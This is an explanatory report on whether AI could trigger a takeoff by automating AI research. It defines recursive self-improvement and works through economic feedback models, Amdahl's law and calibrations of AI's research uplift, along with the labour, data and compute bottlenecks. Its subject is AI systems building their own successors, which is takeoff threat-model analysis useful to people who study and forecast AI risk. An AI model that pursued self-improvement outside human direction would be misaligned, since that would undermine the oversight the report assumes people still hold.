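# Leading Indicators of an AI Takeoff: AI's Share of AI Research, Dependence on Human Data, and Inference Cost

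## What a takeoff is and what AI research runs on

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems improve AI fast enough that progress keeps accelerating, without faster growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computer chips. This could happen because building AI is intellectual work, and AI systems can do a growing amount of intellectual work. If each generation of systems helps build its successor more than the previous generation did, progress could keep accelerating.

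Three quantities might give early warning of such a period: the share of the thinking in AI development that AI systems do, how much the best models depend on data that people produce, and the cost of running a model relative to what it can do. These concern, respectively, the labour, data and computation that AI research runs on.

### From Good's argument to "RSI"

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

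The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it in 2001, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists. He meant a program that understands and rewrites itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his 2007 description of a "seed AI", a system built to do this.

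The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, which use "foom" for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could speed up the making of computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Yudkowsky replied that much depends on how quickly a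 competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and he thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

Yudkowsky went further in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). He argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or explode, with almost no chance of anything in between. AI systems now help to build AI, and progress has so far done neither. That counts against a strict reading of his claim, though he was describing a process turned wholly on itself, and people still direct AI research.

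The phrase "recursive self-improvement", usually shortened to RSI, has since become common in the AI industry. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, has called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's capital spending (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*). Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, note that everyone who uses the term means that AI capabilities in some way help produce better AI. Beyond that, people use the term to mean different things.

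Some people apply the term to any such feedback. METR's researchers put Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in this group. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also uses it this way. He wrote in June 2025 that scientists' use of AI was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this differs from an AI rewriting its own code unaided (Fortune, 2025). Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explicitly counts cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon die out.

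Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires a closed loop that yields bigger gains each round and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI development without meeting these conditions, because friction will reduce the gains.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement (RSI) more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and add that "we are not there yet". Their definition is still looser than Yudkowsky's original picture in one respect, because the AI builds a new system and need not alter itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the replacement of human AI researchers "easy RSI" and an AI's redesign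 of itself "hard RSI".

The same people also use "RSI" in more than one sense. According to Cunningham, Clark's newsletter in June 2026, the month of the Anthropic essay, distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI research. By September 2026, the company was writing in *Research acceleration* (2026) of "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", as if RSI came in degrees. An announcement that RSI has begun can therefore be true in one sense and false in another, so Cunningham, Althoff and their colleagues avoid using "RSI" as a technical term.

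### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

Much of the confusion clears up once four ideas are kept apart. The definitions below follow Cunningham and colleagues.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Chip-making has one, because engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Most technologies have feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time, but a loop can be weak or strong.

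*AI able to do the research* means AI that can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. A company might have such systems and still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption. The ability also doesn't guarantee faster progress. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, progress slows down even if AI does all the research.

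*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that progress keeps speeding up while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. The time between doublings of capability must shrink, so a measure that doubles every twelve months is growing fast but not accelerating in this sense. Full automation is not required, because a fixed number of people could still be doing part of the work. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, feedback in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain such acceleration by September 2026.

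An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense these economists use, means that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Good used the term more loosely, and many writers follow him. The strict sense requires much more than accelerating growth. Suppose successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Growth accelerates forever, but the total time grows without limit as doublings are added, so capability is finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), the intervals add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

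Ord shows that common economic models of AI progress leave out the intermediate case, because in those models any growth faster than steady doubling reaches infinity by a fixed date. He also points out that each round of building a better system and putting it to work takes physical time. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and he reads the models as describing a period of very rapid growth that some limit eventually ends.

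From here on, *takeoff* means a sustained acceleration of AI capabilities driven by AI's own contribution to AI research. A feedback loop alone is not enough, but growth doesn't have to be infinite, and people may still take part in the research. AI companies also keep buying chips and hiring, which can speed up progress too. If progress speeds up because a company has tripled its chips, that is the result of ordinary investment. An acceleration counts as a takeoff only if it would continue even if the chips and staff stopped growing.

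An older definition of takeoff uses world economic output. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. But output could lag well behind AI capabilities, which are themselves hard to measure. Two common measures are the length of the tasks that models can complete and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues regard both as flawed.

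### How a model gets made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection and a program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve each prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is, to a first approximation, the product of one straightforward step repeated on a vast amount of computation.

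Further training then makes the network useful. People write examples of good answers and rate the model's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve tasks, a person, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more common. Once training is finished, the company runs the model to answer questions or carry out work, which is called inference.

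Researchers cannot work out in advance which changes to this recipe will help, so most of their work is trying things. Pachocki calls the field largely an experimental science, in which even the largest training runs sometimes surprise the people who launch them. OpenAI says researchers design an improvement, write tests of model performance, build the software to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process. Epoch AI sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The thinking these phases require is the *cognitive work* of AI development.

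That work draws on five main inputs. Public knowledge of them is uneven.

| Input | What it contributes | Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Choosing questions, designing and interpreting experiments, writing code | Total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025 |
| AI labour | The same kinds of work, done by trained models that run on inference compute | No public data on its share of research spending |
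| Experiment compute | Computation for testing ideas | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 |
| Training compute | Computation for the final training run of a released model | About 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024; four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010 across the field |
| Data | The text, examples, tasks and scores from which a model learns | Very few estimates of what companies spend |

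By this estimate, OpenAI used roughly nine times as much compute to find out what works as it did for the final training runs.

The experiments improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given capability. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company with ten times as many chips and methods that are ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute.

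In the feedback loop behind a takeoff, people and AI systems use experiment compute to find better methods. A company combines those methods with training compute and data to produce a more capable model, then uses that model to help find still better methods.

### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

*Elasticity* measures how strongly each input in the loop affects the output. It is the percentage change in the output caused by a one percent change in one input while the others stay the same. Suppose a bakery hires one percent more bakers, buys no new ovens, and makes 0.6 percent more bread. The elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. As the kitchen fills up, each new baker adds less, and the elasticity falls. Economists can combine the elasticities along a feedback loop to express the strength of the whole loop, and whether progress accelerates depends on the result.

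Elasticities change because inputs depend on one another to different degrees. A baker and an oven are *complements* because each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. If a hundred bakers share one oven, most of them will be waiting to use it. A gas oven and an electric oven are *substitutes* because a bakery short of one can use the other. When one complement is scarce relative to the others, it becomes a *bottleneck* and limits output however plentiful the others become.

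AI labour can substitute for human labour or complement it, depending on the task. If a model writes code as well as an engineer does, it is a substitute, and a company can get more code by running more copies. Model and researcher are complements when only people can judge which experiments are worth running, and adding a lot of AI labour then makes human judgement the bottleneck. Compute for experiments can also be a bottleneck, even if AI does all the thinking, because a large number of AI researchers would achieve little without chips to test their ideas on.

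Nobody yet knows how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest an easy way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two inputs are complements.

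### Indicators and conditions

A *leading indicator* is a quantity that changes before the event it signals. For example, builders apply for building permits months before new houses appear. A lagging indicator changes only once the event is under way. OpenAI's framework gives one of each for when its AI would count as recursively self-improving. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator is much better evidence of acceleration because it measures acceleration directly, but by the time anyone can confirm it, the faster pace has already lasted for months. The leading indicator could appear earlier, but relying on it requires assuming that superhuman research agents speed up research.

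That assumption is the weakest part of Good's argument. He treated a machine's ability to design better machines as *sufficient* for an explosion, meaning that the explosion must follow once the ability exists, but diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it. The ability might still be *necessary*, meaning that no takeoff can happen without it. A petrol car with an empty tank, for example, can't run until somebody fills it, though a full tank doesn't guarantee that it will start.

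Signs of a takeoff that rest on necessary conditions are also one-sided evidence. If a condition really is necessary, a takeoff can't happen until it is met, but meeting it doesn't show that one will happen. For example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2025, and they reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, even assuming that companies would use AI for more and more of their research.

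A necessary condition for a takeoff is also not always a leading indicator. A condition that has held for decades, such as the existence of computers, doesn't help predict when a takeoff will happen, and one that is met only when the takeoff begins gives no warning.

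## Why a takeoff would need all three conditions

AI research runs on labour, data and computation, and a shortage of any of them might prevent a takeoff even if AI systems became excellent researchers. That worry leads to an argument with three premises:

1. If people must do an essential part of the thinking in AI research, progress can go only as fast as those people work.
2. If training needs fresh human-generated data, progress can go only as fast as people produce that data.
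3. If the cost of running models grows faster than their usefulness, a fixed stock of chips yields less and less AI labour.

If all three premises are true, a takeoff needs AI to take over the thinking in AI research, training to stop depending on new human data, and running costs to fall relative to what models can do. The premises come from separate debates, and people who defend one often say little about the others.

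### People as the limit

The labour premise comes from the economics of automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that rapid progress on some tasks cannot keep growth accelerating while people still have to do other essential tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies their model to AI research, treating research as many complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do.

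Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks, and a company has as much AI labour as it can use. Its human researchers can then concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's baseline figure for how easily tasks substitute for one another, the company's research output rises to at most about six times what its people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing.

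Any fixed limit on the research workforce, even a factor of 370, eventually ends the acceleration, because each improvement takes more effort to find than the last. Researchers could discover only once, for example, that duplicated text harms training. A workforce that has reached its limit therefore produces slower and slower growth.

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but progress can keep accelerating if their share shrinks fast enough. The labour premise therefore rules out a takeoff only if the human share stops shrinking or shrinks too slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or how much they would hold research back.

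### People as the source of data

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, defends the data premise in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most work they have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of descriptions of jobs and advice about them, but it rarely records the steps of doing them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself. He thinks companies can get the missing data only by putting models to work in the real economy. In his view, simulations can't substitute for this, because nobody knows what customers or voters will want until they act.

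Reed mainly disputes the idea that automated AI research would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything. A takeoff requires less. AI has to keep getting better at AI research, and Chan and colleagues point out that in this work an agent can change something, run a test and see whether it worked.

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed extends his argument to AI research itself. He says much of the relevant knowledge exists only in researchers' heads or depends on studies that no one has run yet. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for leading AI developers, says in the same article that a shortage of human experts severely limits how fast the company can make them.

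The main reply is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It points out that better software partly means getting the same capability from less data, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Forethought does expect difficulty once AI research passes the level of the best humans, because companies now improve their data by drawing on what experts already know, and AI would then have to create better examples from scratch.

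Forethought argues that this makes every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress is slower but still accelerates. For example, if three doublings would have taken 12, 6 and 4 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 6 months.

This works only if the handicap stays constant. Suppose instead every round of improvement had to wait six months for people to produce new data. No round could then be shorter than six months, so progress could keep accelerating only if each round brought a bigger gain than the one before. If each round also needed more human data than the last, the waits would grow longer. The data premise therefore depends on how the need for human data changes as AI improves, and a need that stays modest would not prevent a takeoff.

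### Chips as the limit

The cost premise rests on a relation that Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: AI labour equals the compute running AI researchers multiplied by the work done per unit of compute. If the number of chips is fixed, AI labour can grow only if each chip does more work. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" because it adds AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

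Tadepalli concludes that a takeoff on fixed chips would fail even if costs only kept pace with usefulness, which is a stricter conclusion than the premise. Automating more tasks would spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly, while new ideas kept getting harder to find. The work done per chip must therefore rise fast enough to outpace that growing difficulty.

More AI labour also doesn't make up for tasks AI can't do. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A takeoff in this model therefore requires growth in both the range of tasks AI can do and the output per chip.

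Tadepalli's "output per chip" includes quality, so a new model that writes better code with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency. A model that costs twice as much to run can therefore satisfy the condition if its work is worth more than twice as much, which makes price alone a poor guide to whether the condition is met.

Tadepalli compares recent trends with the growth of research staff to see whether they are fast enough for a takeoff. Output per unit of compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a score of 1.07. A takeoff needs a score above 1. The range of tasks that AI can do scores 3.45 on a similar scale. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%.

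Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because the data are too weak and the model omits a lot. The model leaves out training data and the compute that experiments use. It supports the labour and cost premises but can't test the data premise.

### Adding AI to a model of discovery

A more general test comes from the economic model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026. It starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In a common form, the model is:

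new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The elasticity of new improvements with respect to A is 1−β, which measures how past progress affects the next discovery.

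For efficiency to accelerate with a fixed number of researchers, that elasticity must exceed 1, meaning that a one percent rise in A must bring more than one percent more new improvements per year. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady growth has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI also estimate it to be below 1 when people do the research.

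Cunningham and colleagues then let AI help. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. This loop has two links, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. Adding the direct effect from Jones's model gives the total:

total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

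Efficiency accelerates on its own when the total is greater than 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and a one percent gain in efficiency raises capability by two percent. If each one percent gain in capability then raises the rate of discovery by 0.15 percent, the loop through AI has a strength of 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, and adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.8. If AI is more helpful and the same gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.35 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.7 and the total is 1.2.

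The difference between a total elasticity of 0.8 and one of 1.2 compounds as efficiency rises. If the total elasticity E stays constant, the number of new improvements per year is proportional to A^E, where A is efficiency. The growth rate is that number divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(E−1). After efficiency has risen tenfold, the growth rate is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, times its starting value if E is 0.8, and 10^0.2, or 1.58, times its starting value if E is 1.2.

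Suppose efficiency was tripling every year at the start. In the first case it is now only doubling every year, and in the second it is growing almost sixfold a year. Staff and chips are the same in both cases and have not grown since the start.

### Where the indicators enter the model

The same gain in a model's capability speeds up discovery more when AI does a larger share of the thinking. If AI can help with only a few steps of research, the steps left to people soon limit the pace, and a better model adds little.

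Dependence on human data affects how much gains in efficiency raise capability. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to capability. If human data is scarce and nothing can replace it, better algorithms raise capability less and less. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

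Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If he is right, a takeoff depends on AI learning to improve training data as people have. Some of that work, such as filtering bad text out of internet data, can't be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help more with the tasks and examples that models learn from after pretraining.

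So far, capability has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, with no sign of this link weakening. But companies also used more and more data over that period, so the trend can't show what would happen if the supply of human data stopped growing.

The cost of running models determines how much AI labour a company gets from its chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model the stock of inference improvements separately from the stock of training improvements. Cheaper inference gives a company more AI labour, which finds further improvements to both. This second feedback loop adds to the one through capability, and could push the total past the threshold when the capability loop alone falls short.

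The second loop looks weak at present. In one METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but progress mostly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human improvements cost an estimated $2,500 of labour for each one percent of extra speed, but the returns to human labour held up much better. If extra AI labour yields so little, making it cheaper does not help much. But this is only one kind of task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

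### Putting numbers on the threshold

To apply their test to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI labour and experiments into a single measure of research effort. They then rearrange the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured over a period of steady growth. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff and experiment compute have also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

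Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how efficiency affects capability. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. On this scale, a one percent rise in training compute is associated with a rise of about 6.5 percent in capability. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a tenfold gain in either is worth about 15 ECI points.

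That leaves the effect of capability on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They can still work out how large it would need to be. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, it must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. This makes sense because producing one ECI point takes roughly a 15% gain in efficiency, and the loop strengthens itself only if the extra point gives back more than that.

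Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one ECI point apart. By this measure, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude multiplied their productivity by four, which is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6, but a self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1.

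The weaker of the two invented cases above also comes to 0.6 in this form, and growth slowed in that case even though AI was helping. AI progress has not slowed in recent years, but companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and the table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still triples every year.

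| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed from one ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining; used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, by a higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% a point is already above the threshold. But 9% is probably too high. It relies on staff judging their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research, so doubling what people get done less than doubles research output. However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may well have added more per point than earlier ones.

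METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft." It says the effect of capability on discovery is the most uncertain part and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling a takeoff in or out.

If AI took over all of the research, and the amount of AI labour then rose in proportion to efficiency, the last two numbers in the formula would multiply to 1 and the outcome would depend on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of that return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, the uncertainty range for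 two of the three areas extends below 1, and progress would slow down if the return were that low.

The estimate of 0.6 is compatible with Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which met both conditions, because a loop can be too weak now and still pass the threshold later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has been adding to research so far, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually become strong enough if the trends in AI's abilities and efficiency continued.

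### The authors' evidence for and against

Because the calibration is so rough, Cunningham and colleagues also weigh other evidence. They cite a comparison of AI and human judgement at Anthropic as evidence for an acceleration. Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than human researchers about what to do next in AI research half the time. By April 2026, a newer model did so 64% of the time. This matters because choosing what to do next is one of the steps where people might have remained essential.

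OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. This growth also means research effort has been growing faster than the calibration assumes. Unless discoveries have sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

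They also cite forecasts. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about what an AI could do, which might not accelerate progress.

Three things could prevent an acceleration. AI agents show signs of running out of easy improvements quickly, as they did with NanoGPT. Capability may also depend on data, and compute for experiments could run short.

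The evidence for a takeoff mostly shows that AI is contributing more to research. Much less is known about what happens once AI contributes a great deal, and the evidence against a takeoff concerns that later stage.

### Buying more of everything

All three premises assume that people, human data and chips are in limited supply, but a company with a successful AI product can use its revenue to hire more researchers, pay experts to produce more data and build more data centres. This spending could make capability accelerate even if AI did little of the research.

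Cunningham and colleagues add this possibility to their model, drawing on work by Tom Davidson and others. More capable AI produces more economic output, which pays for more compute and data, and these make AI more capable still. The output can be that of a whole economy or the revenue of one company. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of three channels exceeds 1:

- AI improves the algorithms that make AI more capable, as before.
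- AI earns money that buys training compute and data, which raise capability directly.
- AI earns money that buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The channel through training compute and data needs no AI researchers, and it could sustain an acceleration by itself. For that to happen, leaving data aside, each extra point on the ECI scale used above would have to increase spending on training compute by about 15%. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual increase. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what AI can already do.

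AI companies can also get around the shortage of data by buying more. They now pay outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for it, according to Transformer, and Davidson told the publication that "the market economy will find a way." If more businesses used AI, that would also produce some of the practical data that Reed thinks is missing. But progress would then depend on how fast businesses adopt AI, as he predicts.

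The economic route is slower than the software one. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, which is very fast, but the growth rate is not rising. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The size of the economy also eventually limits spending.

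There is little sign yet of an economy-wide feedback loop. Nine in ten executives in a large survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive economic growth and reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present." The loop within a single company is already running, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

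This report does not count an acceleration that depends on buying ever more chips and staff as a takeoff. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument about takeoffs, but it does limit what the argument covers. Capabilities could improve dramatically faster, with much the same consequences for the world, while people still did most of the thinking.

The two routes can also work together. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes fixed hardware to isolate the effect of software. It adds that hardware would probably keep growing, which makes an explosion more likely than the analysis implies.

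### How strict the requirement is

With staff and chips fixed, the labour condition is close to a strict requirement, because ideas get harder to find and a fixed number of people can't supply the extra research effort. The part of the work that only people can do has to keep shrinking, but AI doesn't have to do all of the work by any particular date. An acceleration could begin while the part that needs people is still substantial.

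The cost condition is equally strict if it means that each chip must produce more useful research, but not if it means that models must become cheaper to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop through capability can pass the threshold without any improvement in inference, because better training alone makes each AI researcher more productive. A takeoff could therefore happen while the best model was becoming more expensive to use, if its abilities rose faster than its price.

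The data condition is the least strict. A takeoff would fail if each round of progress needed more new human data than the last and nothing could substitute for it. A takeoff could still happen with a constant need for some human data, or with a one-off slowdown when AI passed the level of the best experts. Companies' heavy spending on human data doesn't show that they couldn't manage without it, because they might buy it simply because it is useful and they can afford it.

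Meeting all three conditions would not guarantee a takeoff, because experiments might need more compute than a company has. If the company's staff and chips had stopped growing and AI's share of the research had leveled off well below 100%, that would be good evidence against a takeoff. If the company kept buying human data or charged more for its newest model, that would be much weaker evidence.

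## What it means for AI to do a share of the research

The claim that AI does half of a company's research could mean that it writes half of the code, completes half of the tasks, replaces half of the working hours or produces half of the value. These shares can differ widely, even within a single project.

Suppose a project has ten tasks and used to take a team 100 hours. The six tasks that involve writing and running code took 40 hours in total. The other four, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results, took 60. The team now gives the six coding tasks to AI but still spends ten hours on them, giving it instructions, checking its work and writing the remaining tenth of the code by hand. AI has written 90% of the code and done most of the work on 60% of the tasks, but it has replaced only 30% of the team's hours.

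AI's share of the value is harder to determine. Without AI, the team would get 30% less research done in the same time. Without people, no research would get done, because AI in this example can't do the other four tasks. The two losses add up to 130%, so they can't be shares of one total. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about farming on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields if they had no machines, but nothing would be produced without farmers.

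AI's *work share* is the share of tasks it does, weighted by the hours each would take people without AI. In the example it is 40%. *Research uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies what a given group of researchers gets done. The team now finishes in 70 hours instead of 100, so the uplift is about 1.4. Work share describes the first indicator more naturally, but uplift is closer to what a takeoff depends on.

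### Why the last human tasks matter most

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to research. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster than people did, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the new working time as a share of the old. People still need 1 − s for their own tasks, and AI needs s/k for the rest. In the example, s is 0.4, and k is 4 because 40 hours of work now takes 10. The formula gives 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.4.

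| AI's work share | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole speeds up 9.2 times, and the human tasks take up 92% of the remaining time. Making AI another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 9.9. Giving AI nine-tenths of the remaining human work instead would raise it to 50. A nine-point rise in AI's share of the work therefore matters far more from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 59%.

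These limits are lower than Tadepalli's in the previous section because Amdahl's law assumes every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, while his model lets extra work on one task partly make up for a shortage on another.

Amdahl's law became a point of dispute over *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In its model, AI speeds up AI research 5-fold once it can do all the coding, 25-fold once it matches the best human researchers, and eventually 2,000-fold. Under the law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if at most one hour of work in every 2,000 is not accelerated, or about one hour per researcher per year. Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that this is implausible because AI research involves so many different activities, some of which will be hard to automate.

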